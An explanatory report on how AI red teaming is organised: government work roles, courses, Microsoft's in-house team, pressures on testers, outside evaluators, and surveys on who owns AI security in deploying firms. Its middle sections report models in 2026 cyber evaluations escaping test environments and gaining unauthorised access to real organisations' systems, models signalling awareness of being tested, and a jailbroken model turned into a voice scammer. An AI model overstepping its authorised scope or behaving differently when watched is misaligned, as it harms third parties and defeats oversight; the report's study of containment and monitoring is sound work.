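NIST made AI security a competency area. *Incorporating AI Tasks, Knowledge, and Skills in the NICE Framework* (Prebil, 2024) lists systems testing, research and privacy compliance as examples of roles to which such an area can apply. Under this approach, AI security is something a tester or privacy officer should know about rather than a job title. But Karen Wetzel wrote in NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* that work roles might need to be updated or developed to deal with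 AI.

The latest version of NIST's NICE Framework has no work role for AI. In December 2025, *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements to the competency area. The only new role in *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released in April, covers supply chain risks for technology products. NIST's *NICE Framework Public Comments* lists two other roles proposed at the same time, one in risk management and one in running training programmes.

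The description of the AI competency area also now focuses less on attacks. An earlier version, which CISA reproduces, began with the ability to secure AI against cyberattacks. The December 2025 version refers to understanding AI systems and using them securely, which would apply to almost anybody who works with a chatbot. A one-sentence description is weak evidence, since the detail is in the 90 statements. But a competency area contains no tasks, so adding this one did not give anybody the duty of attacking a language model.

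NIST is willing to create roles built around a technology. Its *Change Logs* record that in March 2025 it created one for engineers who secure operational technology, the computers that run factories and power stations. It could later create one for AI.

The *Cyber Workforce Framework* from the CIO of the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, contains 74 work roles, several of them specific to AI. Infosec Institute's *What is the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity?* counts 42 in the NICE framework. Isnor's *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (2026) shows where the AI roles fit in the department's framework and which office is responsible for each.

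| Defense Department work role | Group | Office responsible | Rough civilian equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team Specialist | Cyber effects | Principal cyber adviser | Cyber red teamer |
| Vulnerability Assessment Analyst | Cybersecurity | Chief information officer | Penetration tester |
| AI Test & Evaluation Specialist | Data and AI | Chief digital and AI officer | Test engineer who knows machine learning |
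| AI Risk & Ethics Specialist | Data and AI | Chief digital and AI officer | Adviser on harmful or unfair uses |
| Software Test & Evaluation Specialist | Software engineering | Under secretary for research and engineering | Software tester |

No role is titled AI red teamer. The closest is the AI Test & Evaluation Specialist. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* lists 24 core tasks for the role, one of which is to test AI tools against adversarial attacks under realistic conditions. Others include planning tests, testing hypotheses with statistics and examining how users interact with a system. The required skills include finding bias in data and outputs. None of the 24 tasks mentions breaking into the network around the model.

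So the department assigned attacks on AI to a test engineer rather than a hacker. This job combines the statistical work of a machine learning team with some of the content testing that NVIDIA assigns to ethicists and other specialists. In a 2025 listing from DoD Cyber Exchange, no other role had testing AI against attacks as a task, even an optional one. That listing may be older than the Red Team Specialist role, so it doesn't rule out that the department's red teams also test AI. But a red teamer and an AI tester who work on the same system will report to different offices, and someone will have to coordinate their work.

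The absence of an AI red teamer from both lists is weak evidence that the occupation doesn't exist, because such lists can add an occupation long after it is established. Isnor records the Red Team Specialist role as an addition in the framework's current version, although the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, took up red teaming in the 1980s.

For now, a person can also hold the AI testing role without having met a common standard for it. The department plans to phase in basic qualification requirements, which staff can meet through a degree, a training course or a certificate. Isnor gives the date as February 2027 for cyber effects, the group that includes red teamers, and February 2028 for data and AI.

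### Courses and certificates

Training companies have moved faster than the government. OffSec, known for its penetration testing certificate, sells a course called Advanced AI Red Teaming. OffSec's *AI-300* lists a starting price of $1,749 for 50 to 100 hours of material on attacking language models, groups of agents, document retrieval and the servers behind them. Students then take a 24-hour practical exam.

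OffSec's *Introducing OSAI* describes the certificate as meant for experienced penetration testers, red teamers and security engineers. OffSec's *OSCP to OSAI* (2026) tells holders of the company's penetration testing certificate that they already have the mindset for AI red teaming. OffSec profits when they buy a second certificate, so it would say this in any case. The length of the course is stronger evidence that AI red teaming is not a separate profession. At 40 hours a week, even the longest version takes two and a half weeks, which is reasonable for a specialism within a profession but very short for a profession.

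The title of the SANS Institute's *SEC536* course, "Adversarial AI - Penetration Testing AI Systems", suggests the same conclusion. The institute has also proposed new job titles for the age of AI. Its examples include AI Governance Lead and AI Incident Response Orchestrator but not AI red teamer, though the full list may be longer.

The label already appears as a professional title in a CISA training catalogue, which lists a course for a "Certified AI Red Teaming Professional" and links it to the NICE framework, although the framework has no such role. An employer who sees this title on a CV should ask what the exam involved, because no public body has defined what a holder must know.

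A practical exam such as OffSec's is better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice test because the candidate has to attack a working system. But it still measures the part of the job that most resembles penetration testing. Passing it doesn't show that the candidate can estimate how often an attack succeeds, let alone recognise a dangerous diet plan. An employer hiring someone to test the recruiting tool's security could reasonably prefer a candidate with the certificate to an otherwise similar one without it, but the certificate would be almost irrelevant to reviewing the tool's letters and scores.

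### What demand for AI skills can show

If AI red teaming were becoming a profession, employers would presumably be advertising for AI red teamers. OffSec cites a 2025 survey by ISC2, an association of security professionals, in which 41 per cent of respondents called AI a critical skill, but demand for AI skills is a much broader measure than demand for red teamers.

That figure is not a count of people who test language models. Wetzel's article for NIST separates the security of AI, which means protecting AI systems from attack, from security through AI, which means using AI to do security work such as spotting unusual activity on a network. Employers may ask for AI skills when hiring an analyst who will use a chatbot to summarise alerts or a manager who will write the company's policy on chatbots. Testing language models is one small part of the security of AI, so demand for AI skills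 could grow without creating any jobs testing these models.

A count of job advertisements that mention attacks on AI systems would be a better measure, although counting by title alone could miss some relevant jobs and include others that aren't relevant. Many penetration testers now test chatbots under their old job title. Official definitions of AI red teaming also differ, so an "AI red teamer" may break into servers at one company and write abusive prompts and label the replies at another.

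If employers start requiring the experience that OffSec expects of its students, it will be hard to enter AI testing without an established security career. That requirement would have excluded the artist and the game designer who were attacking language models in 2022, when even a professional red team was learning from people on Twitter.

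## How do AI developers divide testing between staff and outsiders?

AI developers use both their own staff and outsiders to attack their models before criminals do. Staff know how a product works and can look inside it, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Outsiders have less to lose by reporting bad news, although some depend on the developer for their next contract. In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that their models had attacked real organisations during tests at the same contractor, because nobody had made sure that the test environment was closed.

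### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft trains some models itself and builds many products on language models. Its AI Red Team is the best documented group of in-house testers. Ray's July 2024 article for Microsoft, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, describes how Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018 from cybersecurity experts. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi led researchers studying whether generative AI could harm people, including through faults that nobody had exploited on purpose. The two groups combined and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. By 2024, the members spoke 17 languages.

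The team's work changed along with its staff. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team mostly tested application security in 2021 and increasingly looked for harmful content as well in later years. By October 2024, it had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. The eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from this work also give a fair idea of the people such a team needs.

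| Lesson | Who can act on it |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can do and where people will use it | Somebody who knows the product and its customers |
| You don't need gradients to break an AI system | Patient testers who write well |
| Red teaming is not the same as safety benchmarking | Testers who can define a new kind of harm, and a separate team for benchmarks |
| Automation can help to cover more risks | Engineers who build and maintain tools such as PyRIT |
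| The human element is crucial | Subject experts and people who know the customers' languages and cultures |
| Harmful content is common but hard to measure | People who can label many outputs consistently |
| Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones | Penetration testers, for flaws such as the outdated FFmpeg component |
| The work of securing AI systems is never complete | Staff who are still there to test again after a fix |

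In its lesson about benchmarks, Microsoft explains why it gives some testing to other teams. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that lets developers compare models, but it can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Partner teams run the benchmarks, while the red team explores harms that no benchmark covers yet. In one operation, the red team connected a jailbroken model to speech software and produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. This showed that such a scam was technically possible, but not how many people would fall for it.

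Other harms only become visible when a prompt is repeated many times. To test whether an image generator associated jobs with a gender, the team wrote prompts describing people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the images by hand. This takes patience but hardly any knowledge of security. Conversations with distressed users required more expertise. The team was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe a situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harm to the user by severity. Such guidelines should let a red teamer handle more conversations without a psychologist present.

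Microsoft's AI Red Team passes the problems it finds to others to fix. According to Ray, the red team sends a problem to the company's Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how serious the threat is, and then other specialists deal with it. Microsoft likewise calls red teaming the first step, before the company measures, manages and governs the risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that product teams, not red teamers, have the resources to develop fixes.

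Suppose the recruiting tool were a Microsoft product and a red teamer got it to write an insulting letter. The measurement team would find out how often the tool insults candidates, and the product team would change the instructions or add a filter. Measurement makes sense for a fault that appears only some of the time, but an outdated component needs an update with or without it.

An advantage of separating the teams is that the people who built a product do not decide whether an attack on it succeeded. Separation also creates two points where a finding can get stuck. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the number of operations but not the share of findings that product teams fixed, and these accounts all come from Microsoft. They are good evidence of how the company organises the work but much weaker evidence of how well the handover functions.

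### What gets in the way of in-house testing

People who test for a company may speak more candidly to an outside interviewer. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or had related duties. They included internal and outsourced red teamers, engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, a product manager, university researchers and an expert in crisis management. Ren, Cheon and Li used two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

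Ren and colleagues describe three ways organisations weaken their own tests. One, which they call organisational resistance, occurs when testers find a serious flaw and the organisation opposes the change needed to fix it. Late testing makes this more likely. Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes began just before release, when a redesign costs the most.

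One outsourced tester worked on a system for predicting the weather. Managers were pleased when his team got it to produce an entertaining report of a fictitious disaster, and considered using the idea on social media. But they were furious when the testers showed that they could interrupt the system itself. The managers ordered the attacks to stop, and the defenders could not fix the flaw, which was in the design. Another outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later.

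Organisational inertia means that a test finds little because of how the organisation set it up, not because the product is safe. One participant said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in that training, where their colleagues have already prepared defences. Another said that a manager told testers to use their imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. A test engineer would probably object, because rerunning old attacks is how a company discovers that a fix has stopped working.

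Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" for an organisation that removes only the worst harms and does just enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online retailer said her company didn't want to be the least compliant in its industry, so it aimed to be the "second least". The expert in crisis management tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Such a list is easy to test against, but a wrong answer that contains none of the terms will pass.

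Testers also had little power to press their concerns. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another project's red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually moved the task of reviewing AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Some participants had to propose fixes as well as find faults. Microsoft can keep those jobs separate, but a company with eight testers may not be able to.

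These interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and then through referrals from other participants. More than half had under a year of experience, and five worked at universities. The researchers did not ask the managers whom participants described for their accounts. They also excluded people whose testing did not concern harm to users, so the sample provides little evidence about conventional security testing. The lists of sensitive terms reflect Chinese regulation of online content, and a company elsewhere may face different minimum requirements.

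The cost of late changes does not depend on the country, and the late testing and hurried launches that Cobalt and Majumdar et al. describe would create the same pressure. The finding about resistance is therefore the most likely to hold elsewhere. Resistance also matters when choosing between staff and outsiders, because both testers who described pressure to go easy on the defenders worked for outsourcing firms. An outside tester whose client or boss wants a particular result can be in much the same position as an employee.

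### What developers say about outside testers

Developers describe outside testing as evidence for decisions they make themselves. Google (2026) says its own testing combines large-scale evaluations with red teaming of models and products. In a document for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Google says it may bring in external evaluators if it needs their expertise for an "additional signal" of how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability.

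Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the company's own assessments of the Muse Spark model and a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed, meaning that the model's output often indicated that it was in a test. Apollo could compare Muse Spark with other models because it had tested them, which Meta's staff would find harder to do with competitors' unreleased products. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently with customers. Meta did a follow-up analysis and released the model.

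OpenAI (2026) describes independent testing as a way to validate and better understand risks before deployment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that outside partners build more varied test environments than the company could alone. Both companies sometimes give outsiders a version of a model with fewer safeguards than customers get. In the public version, separate programs called classifiers can block dangerous requests, so evaluators who want to know what the model itself could do for a criminal have to test it without them.

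Three kinds of outsider do this work, and their positions differ in ways that affect what they can find and publish.

A contractor such as Irregular, which tests models for several leading developers, offers specialised staff and ready-made tests. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* names two of Irregular's own test suites, one of them made up of multi-stage attacks. Using one contractor makes the results for different developers easier to compare, but a mistake in its test environment can affect them all. The work is also rushed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says a typical round runs thousands of simulations or more in 48 to 72 hours. Finally, the companies whose models the contractor judges are also its clients.

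The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government and does not depend on fees from developers. It runs its own tests on models from several developers, and when one of these tests went wrong in July 2026, it published its own account. It still needs developers' cooperation to get access to an unreleased model or one without its classifiers.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, can independently review work by a developer or its contractors. Anthropic proposed a review of its incidents in which METR could read all the transcripts and send new inputs to the models involved. With that access, METR could check Anthropic's interpretation instead of relying on a summary. But the review could not begin until Anthropic agreed to the terms. Anthropic was discussing the review on 30 July and was still planning it on 31 August.

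### Tests that reached real organisations

Cybersecurity evaluations are often flag-hunting exercises like Crucible's, set on a simulated network. Because the model is told to attack and runs with reduced safeguards, someone has to make sure it can reach only the simulation.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached the internet during exercises in Irregular's environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. It had begun its review a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact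 had not noticed anything.

OpenAI then disclosed a case at Irregular on 4 August, and Meta did so on 5 August. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google disclosed its case last, in September, although Irregular had told all four companies in late July. Anthropic, however, says that it found the incidents itself on 24 July and notified Irregular on 27 July.

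AISI had a separate incident during the same weeks. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but some used outside accounts and services in ways AISI had not authorised. OpenAI says AISI counted 19 such events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Who ran the environment | Did anyone intend internet access? | How the developer found out |
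|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | Irregular | No | Its own review of old transcripts |
| OpenAI's models | Irregular | No | Irregular told it on 29 July |
| Meta's model | Irregular | No | Irregular told it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and another developer's models | AISI | Yes | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August |

### Who was supposed to contain the tests?

The companies explain the open connection at Irregular in different ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI also refers to a misconfiguration in the test environment. Anthropic also describes a misconfiguration, but traces it to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

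Anthropic's disclosures about the tests support the explanation that the two companies misunderstood what they had agreed, rather than that one of them misconfigured its own machines. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines on Irregular's side had it, and neither company checked the prompt's claim about Irregular's network. Irregular seems to accept part of this, since it plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers to prevent future misunderstandings.

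Anthropic says either company could have tested every route to the internet before the exercise, watched the logs as it ran, and read more of the transcripts afterwards. In their statements, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not name a team responsible for confirming beforehand that the environment was sealed. Irregular was in the best position to do this because it controlled the environment, but the developers had a strong reason to ask for proof because they had supplied models with reduced safeguards. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester also directed her questions to the developer, asking Meta in a letter about its own containment and monitoring, and about how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

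Reading a sample of transcripts was unlikely to reveal the problem, which occurred in only six of 141,006 runs. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 94 per cent chance of missing all six. Anthropic later said that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests, although it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. Irregular adds that the models usually strayed late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring software helps little because it flags the attacks that the model is supposed to carry out.

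However, only the models' behaviour was rare. An engineer could probably have found the open connection in minutes by trying to reach an outside address from the test machines, a routine task for a network engineer or penetration tester. Although the test involved some of the most advanced models, preventing the failure mostly required conventional security work and an agreement about who would do it.

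AISI designed, ran and monitored its own test, and it noticed the problem sooner than Irregular did. AISI's evaluation began on 25 July, and security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, AISI contained the activity within about an hour. At Irregular, some incidents went unnoticed for roughly three months. AISI also made a mistake by not explaining in its instructions how the models could use the internet. These are only two cases, but they suggest that an incident is easier to catch when one organisation has both the logs and the authority to stop the test.

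Outsiders also had trouble establishing the extent of the incidents. Irregular says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts thought Irregular's post left important questions unanswered, and that the post did not give the number of incidents. Irregular says it waited for "all relevant customers" to comment before it published. Since Google's case became public about a month after the post first appeared, either Irregular did not count Google among those customers or it revised the post later. Either way, Irregular's duty to its clients delayed what the public could learn from it.

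### What the companies changed

Anthropic has described its changes in the most detail. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had resumed them after adding new controls. One is a classifier that looks for attempts to leave the test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to damage outside the test environment. Bringing the work in-house would therefore not have removed the risk by itself.

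It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- By default, the test environment has no internet access, and somebody verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the evaluators have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and without an internet connection.
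- They confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not attack. It gives boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
- A monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise watches each run, and alerts a person and ends the run if the model exceeds them.

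The fourth practice would have prevented the contradiction in the July cases, because an instruction not to use the internet remains valid when somebody has left a connection open. The practices resemble the rules of engagement that penetration testers agree with a client, except that the model must also receive them. They give most of the duties to the evaluator. The more rigorous supplier checks that Anthropic promised in July matter at least as much, because a contractor with 72 hours to deliver has an incentive to rush verification.

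Denying internet access by default will not suit every test. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose realism without access, since real attackers use the internet, and AISI enabled it for the same reason. For such tests, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

The other companies' first statements were mostly about plans. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would review how it identifies risky outside tests, agrees their scope, decides on requests for internet access, and sets conditions for stopping a test and reporting incidents. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Irregular also promised a paper on good practice, and OpenAI said it would contribute. Meta promised a full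 retrospective once it had the facts.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders more permanent access. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer but answer to another organisation. The pledges alone do not show that any have started work.

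An outside evaluator who gets access for a few days sees only what the developer has prepared. Somebody who is there all year could read transcripts as they appear and ask why a test has fewer safeguards than the last one. The July incidents suggest some terms the agreements would need. The models strayed on Irregular's side, so an evaluator at Anthropic would have needed the right to inspect a contractor's set-up as well. The evaluator should also be able to have a test stopped and to publish a finding without the developer's approval.

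Embedding could also make an evaluator less independent. One tester whom Ren and colleagues interviewed thought that knowing how colleagues had trained a model made red teamers less creative, and an evaluator who shares an office with the developers could become less creative for the same reason. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, but it would also reduce the familiarity that makes embedding useful. A developer could also keep sending its models to organisations such as AISI, which run tests on their own machines and can stop the tests without asking the developer.

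## Who is responsible for testing in organisations that deploy language models?

A developer can choose its own staff or an outside evaluator to attack a model. The employer with the recruiting tool has the same choice, but it may not have decided who makes it. The IT department connected the tool to email, recruiters use it every day, the security team looks after the network, and a supplier wrote most of the code. Each could reasonably assume that another has tested the tool.

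Several organisations have surveyed companies about who is in charge of AI security. The results differ widely and could be used to argue that the security team is in charge, that the head of IT is, or that the departments cannot agree.

### What five surveys asked

The oldest survey appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). The alliance, a non-profit association, collected 300 responses from IT and security professionals in the summer of 2025. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* adds that, in the same survey, dedicated AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups all helped deploy AI.

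The security company Acuvity surveyed more than 275 US executives at about the same time. The results now appear under the name of Proofpoint, another security company, in *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025), but Sutherland (2025), in *A Lack of AI Governance Leads to Additional Security Risks*, credited the same figures to Acuvity. The *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) from Pentera, which sells automated security testing, covers 300 senior people at US companies with at least 3,000 employees.

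HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security software that includes simulated attacks, surveyed IT and security leaders. Its press release reports 250 respondents, but *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (HiddenLayer, 2026) refers to research from more than 500 security professionals. ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells courses and credentials in AI risk, ran the largest survey. Its respondents work in auditing, governance, security and privacy.

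Three job titles recur in the answers. The chief information officer (CIO) runs IT, the chief technology officer (CTO) usually runs engineering, and the chief information security officer (CISO) runs security. Questions in quotation marks in the table are verbatim, and the rest are paraphrased.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | Which team leads in protecting AI | Security team 53% |
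| Acuvity, in Proofpoint | August and September 2025 | Over 275 US leaders in security, IT, risk and compliance | "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" | CIO or IT 29%, chief data officer 17%, infrastructure or operations 15%, CISO or security 14.5%, CTO or engineering 12%, shared 10% |
| Pentera | December 2025 | 300 US executives in security and IT | "Who owns the security of your AI ecosystem within your organization?" | Shared 56%, security 20%, IT or infrastructure 16%, outside provider 6%, application team 2%, nobody 1% |
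| HiddenLayer | Published March 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | Whether departments are in conflict over who owns AI security controls | Yes 73% |
| ISACA | Published March 2026 | Over 3,400 professionals worldwide | Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or serious error | Board or executives 28%, CIO or CTO 18%, CISO 13%, do not know 20% |

### Why the answers disagree

The surveys' results differ partly because they asked about different duties. At the employer, the IT department deploys the recruiting tool by connecting it to email and the applicant database. The security team secures it by restricting access and watching for intrusions. A compliance officer may govern it by writing the rules on what recruiters can use it for. If it leaks every application, the chief executive will have to answer for the harm. So a company's security team could lead in protecting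 AI, as 53 per cent of respondents told the Cloud Security Alliance, even if hardly anyone there would hold the CISO ultimately responsible for a disaster.

Acuvity's results are harder to reconcile with Pentera's. The two surveys, conducted only a few months apart, both asked senior people in the United States who was in charge of AI security, yet 10 per cent called it a shared responsibility in one and 56 per cent in the other. The wording probably matters a good deal. Respondents asked who has "primary" responsibility will tend to choose one department even if several do the work, while those asked who "owns" something can more easily answer that it is shared. The companies Pentera surveyed were also larger on the whole, since Acuvity included organisations with as few as 500 employees.

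The respondents' own jobs could affect the answers too. Acuvity's sample included CIOs and chief data officers, and theirs were the two offices that most respondents named. However, people do not simply name their own department. In Pentera's survey, 43 per cent of respondents worked in IT, but only 16 per cent of answers gave AI security to IT. (Pentera calls its respondents CISOs throughout, although its breakdown by role lists only 19 per cent as CISOs and 29 per cent as CIOs.)

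The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders* gives a simpler reason for the CIO's lead in Acuvity's survey: CIOs typically oversee the first adoption of a technology. If so, AI security at some of these companies may just have stayed with the department that bought the software, without the company choosing the CIO for it.

In ISACA's survey, 20 per cent of respondents did not know who was responsible, while 1 per cent in Pentera's survey said that AI security had no defined owner. An auditor may not know who holds a duty that executives three levels up helped to assign, so ISACA's figure does not show that a fifth of organisations have nobody responsible. It does suggest that many employees would not know where to send a serious finding. Location also seems to matter, because KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* reports that half of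 the respondents in Oceania named boards and executives, compared with 28 per cent worldwide.

HiddenLayer's 73 per cent is compatible with any of these results, since departments can argue about a duty whether one or several of them hold it. The press release does not define conflict, so a dispute about who pays for a filter could count the same as a refusal to fix a dangerous flaw.

The sponsors' headlines are less reliable than their tables. Only 3 per cent of Proofpoint's respondents chose "none" for AI governance. Proofpoint reports in its summary that 39 per cent of organisations lack any form of it, but that figure includes organisations whose rules were inconsistent or unmeasured. In Pentera's survey, 44 per cent of respondents said their insurer requires proof that their AI systems have been penetration tested. Pentera reports this as 44 per cent of cyber insurers, although one insurer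 may cover many respondents.

### Who performs the tests?

The ownership figures don't show who performs the tests. A CIO with primary responsibility for AI security might hire a penetration tester, ask the security team to run the tests, or trust the supplier. Other surveys are more relevant, but they don't show who does the testing either.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a SANS Institute survey of 536 security and IT practitioners. About three-quarters said that their security team had a role in governing the organisation's AI. When asked what this work involved, 30 per cent named AI security assessments and penetration tests, the most common answer, 26 per cent named work with IT and data teams on secure deployment, and 16 per cent named monitoring for breaches. Security staff evidently do some of the testing. But because the survey went to people in security and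 IT, it would mostly miss testing done by others, such as a lawyer who reviews the recruiting tool's letters or a data scientist who checks its scores.

Some companies assign testing to people outside the security team. At Salesforce, which sells business software, the Responsible AI & Technology team red-teams the company's AI products. It tests for vulnerability to deliberate attacks, such as prompt injection, and for harm from ordinary use. Employers that only use AI products, rather than sell them, are less likely to have such a team.

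Companies also use people to check quality. ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* describes a survey by Applause, a software testing company, in which 61 per cent of respondents used people to grade prompts and responses, but only 33 per cent used red teaming while developing applications. A grader who reads the recruiting tool's letters might notice an insulting one, but would have no reason to plant an instruction in a CV.

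Estimates of how many organisations have a dedicated team vary even more than estimates of ownership. In an undated survey by Microsoft, 45 per cent of respondents had a dedicated team for AI security and another 35 per cent planned one. Albany CEO's *Cybersecurity Insiders Warns AI Adoption Is Outpacing Governance in New 2025 Report* (2025) reports that only 7 per cent of organisations have a dedicated AI governance team. A governance team writes and enforces rules, so an organisation could have one kind of team without the other. Neither figure shows whether the teams test systems by attacking them.

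### How much testing happens, and what gets in the way

The surveys even conflict about whether most organisations test their AI systems. IANS, which advises security executives, reported in *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (August 2026) on a survey of 113 CISOs that it ran with the recruitment firm Artico Search. About 71 per cent of their organisations had not yet adversarially tested their AI systems, and 37 per cent said such testing was not currently a priority. Yet 68 per cent of Pentera's respondents said that their red teaming or similar programme tested for prompt injection or other manipulation of language models.

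Chance cannot explain a difference that large, even with only 113 CISOs. The companies Pentera surveyed may test more because they are big. Its respondents may also have counted a few prompts typed into a chatbot as a test, whereas a CISO asked about adversarial testing might think of something more thorough. When Pentera asked another question, only 52 per cent said that they directed penetration testers at their AI systems. Pentera also found that just 4 per cent had no AI-related scenario in their programme, but this is weak evidence that the rest test their language models. The most common scenario, at 72 per cent, was phishing and impersonation with AI-generated messages, which tests whether employees can spot a fake email and need not involve the company's own language models.

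In IANS's results, two-thirds of the organisations had a separate AI policy, but only 16 per cent used AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing.

Pentera also asked respondents for their two biggest obstacles to securing AI.

| Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise inside the company | 50% |
| Not knowing where the company uses AI | 48% |
| Lack of dedicated security tools | 36% |
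| Unclear testing methods | 30% |
| Limited budget | 17% |

Some of the 83 per cent who did not choose budget may still have lacked money, because each respondent could choose only two obstacles. However, these companies spent an average of about $300,000 a year on penetration tests, so most could probably pay for a test of one recruiting tool. A company with 200 employees might answer very differently.

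A bigger budget also doesn't immediately give a company expertise. About 64 per cent expected AI security to increase their budget but not their staff in 2026. They could use the money to hire outside testers, but someone inside the company still has to choose the target, give the testers access and understand the report. Pentera would benefit if companies spent the money on automated testing, although it advises them to invest in skills before buying more tools.

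In the SANS survey, 54 per cent of practitioners said there were no established frameworks for auditing AI, which lends some support to the complaint about methods. A manager who wants to commission a test therefore has no agreed list of what it should contain.

Executives may also be more likely than their staff to think that AI risk management is in place. SANS asked 57 senior security leaders and the 536 practitioners the same question about it. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme, compared with 36 per cent of the practitioners. CIO Dive quotes Bromiley as calling this a perception problem, in which leaders believe in controls that the people running the tools cannot see.

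That interpretation is plausible, but the numbers do not establish it. Bromiley does not match the leaders with practitioners from the same organisations, so the leaders may have worked for companies with better programmes. There were also so few leaders that, even if the two groups agreed, random samples of this size would produce a gap of 14 points or more about one time in 20. Bromiley adds that some leaders claimed both to have a formal programme and to be in the early stages of writing policy. However, 50 per cent gave the first answer and 44 per cent gave the second, so the answers could have come from entirely different people.

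The survey's sponsors also have an interest in how companies respond to it. The SANS Institute sells security training and lists 14 sponsors for the survey, including Google, Microsoft and several security companies. Even so, a programme the staff don't know about is unlikely to get the recruiting tool tested.

### What a developer cannot test for a deployer

Even thorough testing of a language model by its developer cannot show whether an employer's recruiting tool is secure, because the complete system did not exist until the employer connected it to its own data. An employer that has not tested its tool may be falsely reassured by the developer's long report on the model.

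Permissions are the clearest example of the problem. Bromiley notes that AI assistants and agents inherit the permissions of the users and service accounts they run under (a service account is a login for a program rather than a person). Suppose two employers buy the same recruiting tool. One gives it an account that can read only applications for open jobs. At the other, an administrator reuses an old account that can also read payroll records. A planted CV might fool the model equally often at both companies, so the developer would get the same test result for both, but only the second could lose its payroll data.

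Systems also differ in how they connect to other programs. According to IANS, 74 per cent of enterprise AI environments draw data from outside through plug-ins and similar links. Wolfgang Goerlich, one of its advisers, says a company can adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant successfully only if it also secures the systems around the model.

Often there are three organisations involved, because a supplier stands between the developer and the employer. Each can test something that the others can't.

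| What to test | Developer of the model | Supplier of the recruiting tool | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
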